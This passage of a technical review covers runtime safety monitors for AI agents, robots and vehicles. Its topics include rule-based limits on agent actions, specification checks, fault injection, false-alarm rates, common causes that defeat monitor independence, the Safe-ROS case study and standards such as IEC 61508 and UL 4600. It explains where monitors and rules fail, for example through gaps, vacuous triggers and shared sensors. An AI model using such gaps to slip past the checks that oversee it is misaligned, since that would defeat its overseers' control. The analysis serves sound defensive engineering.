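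Without rules, the household robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules, it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 dangerous cases by stopping the robot from pouring onto anything outside a list of permitted objects, such as houseplants. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the result shows that the rules handle known hazards.

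The vehicle's rules came from earlier work on traffic law. One increases the following distance when the car in front is less than 10 m away, whatever the speed. At 72 km/h, the following-distance formula gave 15 m even when both cars brake equally hard, so the rule would act too late in fast traffic, a flaw that a perfect score in eight scenarios doesn't reveal.

The rules that o1 wrote tended to be too narrow or too broad. Its rule on files that an agent must not delete listed only the files in its examples. For the household robot, it turned a vague guideline about spills into a ban on all pouring. One traffic rule applied the speed limit for fog only in the fast lane. The range for the household robot is wide because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper gives 95.56% as both the precision and the share of risky cases caught, but it gives 70.96% as the recall, which is the same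 measure as the share of risky cases caught.

Checking the rules took under 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. Asking the user adds a delay that depends on how quickly they answer.

### Hard limits on open-ended behaviour

An agent that can run any program has no fixed list of actions, so nobody can write a rule for each harmful one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that predefined rules may not cover every case in open-ended settings, which is partly why they let a language model write some of the checks. Their results support this concern, because the 25 handwritten rules match the 25 categories in the test, and a new kind of risk would need a new rule.

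But some rules work without predicting behaviour. A limit of 500 dollars a day on transfers without the owner's confirmation holds whether the agent misunderstood a request, made an arithmetic error or followed a plan nobody imagined. A robot's speed limit likewise holds for any route planner. The pouring rule lists what is allowed and blocks everything else, so it also covers objects its writers never thought of, which a list of forbidden objects would have missed.

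Explicit limits on an agent's actions are worth stating wherever the agent can cause the harm only through an action that the monitor can measure. For example, the monitor can check the amount and recipient of a money transfer. It can also check the recipient of an email, but no simple check can detect misleading text, so an explicit rule can restrict only whom the agent writes to. To check the text, the specification's author has to rely on a person or another learned model.

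The designer can make more of the agent's behaviour measurable by choosing its tools. An agent that needs to read project files could have a tool that opens files in one folder, instead of one that runs any program. The monitor then checks a file name and doesn't have to work out what a program will do. An automatic system such as a payroll script makes the same few calls every month, so its owner can list them all and treat any other call as a fault.

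## Testing the specification and the monitor

A robot's monitor can fail because its program doesn't follow the specification, for example if a programmer types 0.08 m instead of 0.8 m. It can also fail because the specification itself is wrong. The 0.8 m trigger distance, for instance, is too short on a wet floor. Engineers call checking for the first kind of error *verification* and checking for the second *validation*.

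A formal proof shows only that a program, or a model of one, satisfies a formula, and it still holds if the formula specifies the wrong behaviour. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a seminar whose 38 participants included engineers from Waymo, Bosch and Siemens. It concludes that proofs from model checking and theorem proving depend on context, and it treats validating the formal model as a separate problem.

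Testing has the same limitation if the tests come from the specification because, as Troubitsyna and colleagues note, such tests inherit any gaps and inconsistencies in it. If the specification wrongly says 0.08 m, a generated test will put an obstacle at 0.07 m, the robot will brake, and the test will pass. Testing can't replace proof either. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone don't provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot.

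### Checks on the specification

Engineers can detect some errors in a specification before anyone builds the monitor. The faulty rules in the table are invented examples about the robot in the hospital corridor.

| Check | Question | Faulty rule | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Can any trace satisfy all the rules together? | "Always drive at 0.3 m/s or less" and "Reach 0.5 m/s within 10 seconds of power-up" | No trace satisfies both |
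| Vacuity | Can the trigger condition ever become true? | "Cut the power when the scanner measures less than 5 cm" | The scanner can't measure anything closer than 10 cm |
| Realisability | Can the robot obey whatever its surroundings do? | "Slow to 0.3 m/s within 0.5 seconds of a person coming near" | From 1.0 m/s, the robot needs 0.9 seconds |
| Hazard review | Does something deal with every hazard on the list? | "Slow to 0.3 m/s within 0.8 m of an obstacle", as the only rule about movement | Nothing stops the robot at the top of the stairs |

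To check satisfiability, a program searches for a trace that obeys every rule. If none exists, the monitor will report a violation whatever the robot does. In this example, whoever wrote the first rule probably meant it to apply only near people. Even if the program finds a trace, the rules may still prevent the robot from working. If the second rule began "within 10 seconds of a start command", a robot that never received the command would satisfy both rules. The engineer should therefore also have the program search for a trace in which the robot does some of its work.

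To test a rule for vacuity, the engineer can replace its response with something impossible, such as a speed both above and below 1 m/s. If the rule still holds on a model of the robot, its trigger condition never occurs in that model. The model has to include the scanner's minimum range, or the test will accept a rule triggered only by a reading the scanner can't produce, such as 3 cm. It must also include faults, because many safety rules should never be triggered when the machine is working properly.

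In the realisability example, the robot needs 0.9 seconds to slow down, 0.2 to react and 0.7 to brake from 1.0 to 0.3 m/s, so it cannot always meet a shorter deadline. The rule is still satisfiable, because a robot that is already slow obeys it. A program can find the fault by playing a game against the robot's surroundings, as in the synthesis of safety rules. A deadline of 1 second would pass the check, but would fail if the robot's top speed were raised to 1.2 m/s, so the engineer has to repeat the check after such changes.

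The hazard review needs people to check each hazard for a missing rule and each rule for a missing hazard. A hazard without a rule may be acceptable if something else deals with it, as the control tower does for the runway robot. But if a rule has no recorded hazard, maintainers cannot tell whether it is safe to change the rule's margin. Troubitsyna and colleagues suggest using AI to look for gaps in specifications, but warn against relying on its results blindly.

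### Replaying recorded traces

The easiest way to test a finished monitor is to run it on recorded traces. Engineers mark when the machine was in danger and compare those times with the monitor's alarms.

In 2015, researchers did a version of this with an autonomous research vehicle. Its commercial components were closed, so they couldn't add code to report events. Instead, their monitor read messages from the vehicle's internal network and converted them into true-or-false statements. It checked these against rules in metric temporal logic and reported violations as early as it could. In logs from the vehicle's tests, it found violations of several safety requirements. The study showed that a monitor can work without access to the software it checks, which still matters when a manufacturer buys most of its components from suppliers.

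Replaying a log can't show whether an intervention would have worked. The recorded robot kept driving past the point where the monitor would have braked, so the rest of the log doesn't show what would have happened after braking.

Logs also contain few real hazards. If a monitor catches all 30 dangerous episodes in a set of recordings, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 10% of such episodes. To conclude that it misses fewer than 1%, the engineer would need about 300 episodes with no misses. Both figures hold only if the episodes are independent and resemble those the robot will meet later.

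### Simulation and fault injection

In a simulator, the monitor's intervention changes what happens next, and engineers can create as many dangerous episodes as they like. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe one such test in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, in which a monitor checked the distance between a human operator and a robot hanging from the ceiling of a simulated warehouse. The weakness of simulation is the *reality gap*, their term for the difference between a model and the machine it represents. A simulator leaves out any condition, such as a wet floor, that nobody thought to include.

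*Fault injection* means breaking something deliberately and watching whether the monitor responds as specified. For the corridor robot, the tests might include these (the figures are invented):

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| The laser scanner stops sending readings | Start braking within 0.3 seconds |
| Every reading arrives 0.5 seconds late | Treat the readings as missing and brake |
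| The brakes deliver half their normal force | Detect this at the next stop and impose a lower speed limit |
| The monitor's own program crashes | The brakes apply without it |

The last test is easy to forget because the specification mostly describes what a working monitor does.

Farrell and colleagues report tests of a robot arm for capturing space debris. Engineers had written the arm's requirements in FRET. The tests, run in simulation and on a physical arm, showed that monitors could detect injected faults. They also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware. The account gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

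Even when a study gives a rate, it can be hard to interpret. In the 2026 experiments with embedding temporal logic, the calibrated monitor missed 8% of the images in which a simulated car was in the zone around an obstacle. It could have failed briefly near every obstacle, which might do no harm, or completely at one obstacle in twelve. Successive images look alike, so the monitor probably misses several in a row. Test reports should therefore count missed hazards as well as missed images.

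Results from one kind of test can improve another. Farrell and colleagues describe a study of a robot that hands table legs to a person, in which researchers combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments. The researchers used the results of each technique to correct the models or requirements of the others. It remains unclear how to combine such results into one level of confidence. Engineers first have to establish that the techniques all test the same property, which is not obvious when one technique checks a formula and another measures a physical handover.

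### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that checks its rules ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift (10 × 3,600 × 8). If one check in 100,000 produces a false alarm, the robot it monitors stops without cause about three times a shift. A hospital with 20 such robots would have nearly 60 false stops per shift.

If each robot also meets one real hazard per shift, about three of every four stops are false. The staff will soon assume that a stopped robot just needs restarting. To cut false stops to one in 20 shifts, each robot would need a false-stop rate of one in 5.76 million checks.

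One way to reduce false alarms is to require two alarming readings in a row. If the errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion. The second reading adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time, which increases the trigger distance by 26 cm for a robot moving at 1.0 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

In practice, the errors are seldom independent. Sunlight on a polished floor may cause false readings for a whole second, or ten checks, so repeating the reading doesn't help. But the ten false checks cause only one stop. If all false alarms came in runs of ten, one false check in 100,000 would mean about 0.3 stops per shift instead of three. How often the robot stops therefore depends on how the false checks are grouped as well as on their rate.

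A false alarm can cause a crash if the monitor makes a car brake hard in front of a lorry. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević address this problem for self-driving cars in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. Many proposed designs for these cars pair a commander with a monitor. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn that monitors may restrict a system too much. They consider it an open question how to decide which is right when the monitor and a learned component disagree.

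### What defeats independence

As with the reactor's three pressure sensors, common causes can undo most of the benefit of a monitor. If a controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its monitor independently misses one in 100, an error gets past the monitor once in 100,000 hours. If 5% of the controller's errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, it happens about once in 17,000 hours. (The figures are invented.)

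A shared sensor is the most obvious such cause. Engineers can test for it by falsifying the sensor's readings and checking whether anything else prevents the collision.

A shared power supply is easier to overlook. A drop in voltage as the motors start may reset both computers at once. Spring-applied brakes that need electricity to release will then stop the robot. But the walking aid can't safely stop in the middle of a movement, so its monitor needs a separate supply. The test is to cut the power at the worst possible moment.

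Shared assumptions are the hardest to find because testers can't reveal them by disconnecting a component. Two teams may write separate software for separate sensors and both assume that people stand upright, so both systems miss someone who has fallen. Troubitsyna and colleagues caution against claiming diversity without proof that the designs are sufficiently dissimilar. One way to gather evidence is to give both systems the same difficult cases and count how often they fail together. People who worked on neither system should choose the cases, or the cases may contain the same assumptions.

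### Safe-ROS

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies the process industry's approach to an autonomous four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear site. It monitors the robot with a *safety instrumented function*, which is what industrial standards call a protective function such as the reactor's overpressure trip.

The robot's ordinary navigation software, built on the framework ROS, plans a route and sends speed commands. The safety function runs outside ROS as a small agent in Gwendolen, a language for programs that reason from explicit beliefs and plans. It must stop the robot immediately when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The agent has one plan. When it believes the robot is too close to something, it sends a stop signal and adds the belief that the robot has stopped. A third program, the interceptor, normally forwards the speed commands from the navigation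 software to the motors, but replaces them with zero after a stop signal.

| Part | Method | Result | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model checking | If the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped | Deadlines, sensor errors, whether the robot has really stopped |
| Interceptor | Proof about a model of the program | After a stop request, every outgoing speed command is zero; otherwise commands pass unchanged | The actual Python program, message delays |
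| Complete robot | Simulation and laboratory tests | The robot stopped in all the laboratory cases | System-level safety, hardware faults |

The model checker can't express time limits, so for verification the researchers replaced "immediately" with "eventually". A robot that stopped after hitting the wall would satisfy the reworded requirement. They acknowledge this and suggest checking the timing separately.

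In the printed code excerpt used for model checking, the only belief the surroundings can give the agent is "stopped". Unless the full code also generates "too close", the condition in the verified property never becomes true, and the property is vacuous. According to the paper, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. In the model of the interceptor, however, it resumes only after a message with the value "false", and the printed agent code sends only "true". The proof therefore doesn't cover the return to normal driving that the paper describes. A reviewer can investigate both points in the researchers' published code.

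None of the proofs addresses whether 5 cm is the right distance. Given the corridor robot's brakes and reaction time, 5 cm is enough only below about 0.17 m/s, even with a perfect sensor. The printed code also compares 5 cm with the scanner's raw reading. If the scanner is mounted more than 5 cm inside the robot's outline, an obstacle will touch the bodywork before the condition becomes true.

In the simulated tests, the robot visited three inspection points in a nuclear waste store. The safety function stopped the robot so often that the researchers changed the navigation settings, and the function still intervened several times afterwards. The researchers take this as evidence that the function is necessary. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped each time it detected an obstacle within the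 threshold, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials or the stopping distances.

The prototype isn't fully independent, because the two systems use different software but share the robot's laser scanner and computer. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should have separate processors and redundant sensors. They admit that a simple hardware cut-off could do what their agent does, but they chose an agent because they want to add responses a cut-off can't perform, such as driving back to a door. That would help in a nuclear store, where a robot that stops beside a hazard may not be in a safe state. Their plans for future work include fault injection.

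### How much testing is enough

If a guarded press has ten yes-or-no inputs, a test rig that spends ten seconds on each combination can try them all in about three hours. Engineers can then test the fixed cycle step by step. Nobody can list every combination of inputs for a delivery robot. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that coverage is hard even to define for autonomous systems, because testing every requirement or line of code is different from testing every situation on the road. Self-driving cars also have no standard set of test scenarios, so an assessor can't easily tell which ones a manufacturer has left out.

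Some companies extrapolate safety from distance driven. They drive a number of miles without a crash with a safety driver on board, then continue without the driver and extend the estimate. The seminar's participants disagreed about whether this is responsible. A single crash upsets the statistics, and the manufacturer may argue that the crash was exceptional or that the next software version fixes its cause. A new version also weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

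One proposal was to start with the claims in a strong safety case and adjust confidence in them as data arrive from vehicles in use. A monitor can provide such data long before a crash. For example, suppose engineers assumed in the safety case that the corridor robot would brake for a person 20 times a shift, but it brakes 60 times. They should find out whether the extra stops are false alarms or the corridor is busier than they assumed.

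Farrell and colleagues also ask how many tests are enough but give no number. They find the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit what the robot encounters. Most of their workshop's participants came from universities, so the report is better evidence of what researchers consider unsolved than of what companies do.

### What IEC 61508, IEEE 7009 and UL 4600 require

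Standards written for autonomous systems are recent. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey of developers and notes that guidelines for developing and verifying these systems appeared several years later. Before that, developers mostly had standards for conventional safety-critical systems.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a specification of each safety function, similar to the one IEC 61511 requires for a process plant's trip. The *safety integrity level*, from 1 to 4, expresses how reliable the function must be, but a high level doesn't make its rule correct. For a function that works continuously or on frequent demand, level 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard recommends formal methods more strongly at higher levels, but doesn't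 prescribe a particular logic or a way to calculate a trigger distance.

IEEE 7009-2024 covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Benjumea and colleagues say it defines principles, and a working group is preparing a companion standard on interventions during abnormal behaviour. The focus on interventions suits machines such as the walking aid, where finding a safe response is harder than deciding when to act. Whoever writes the specification still has to derive the trigger condition and the intervention for each machine.

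UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many topics that the safety case must address. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show during operation whether the claims still hold. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for safety. The developer of a monitor must therefore justify its rules, margins and claimed independence with evidence, but may choose how to do so.

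Troubitsyna and colleagues describe how hard it is to write standards that give enough technical guidance and are still easy to check. They also worry that companies use standards as checklists. For example, an assessor can confirm that a specification states a trigger distance of 0.8 m without asking what floor the robot will drive on.
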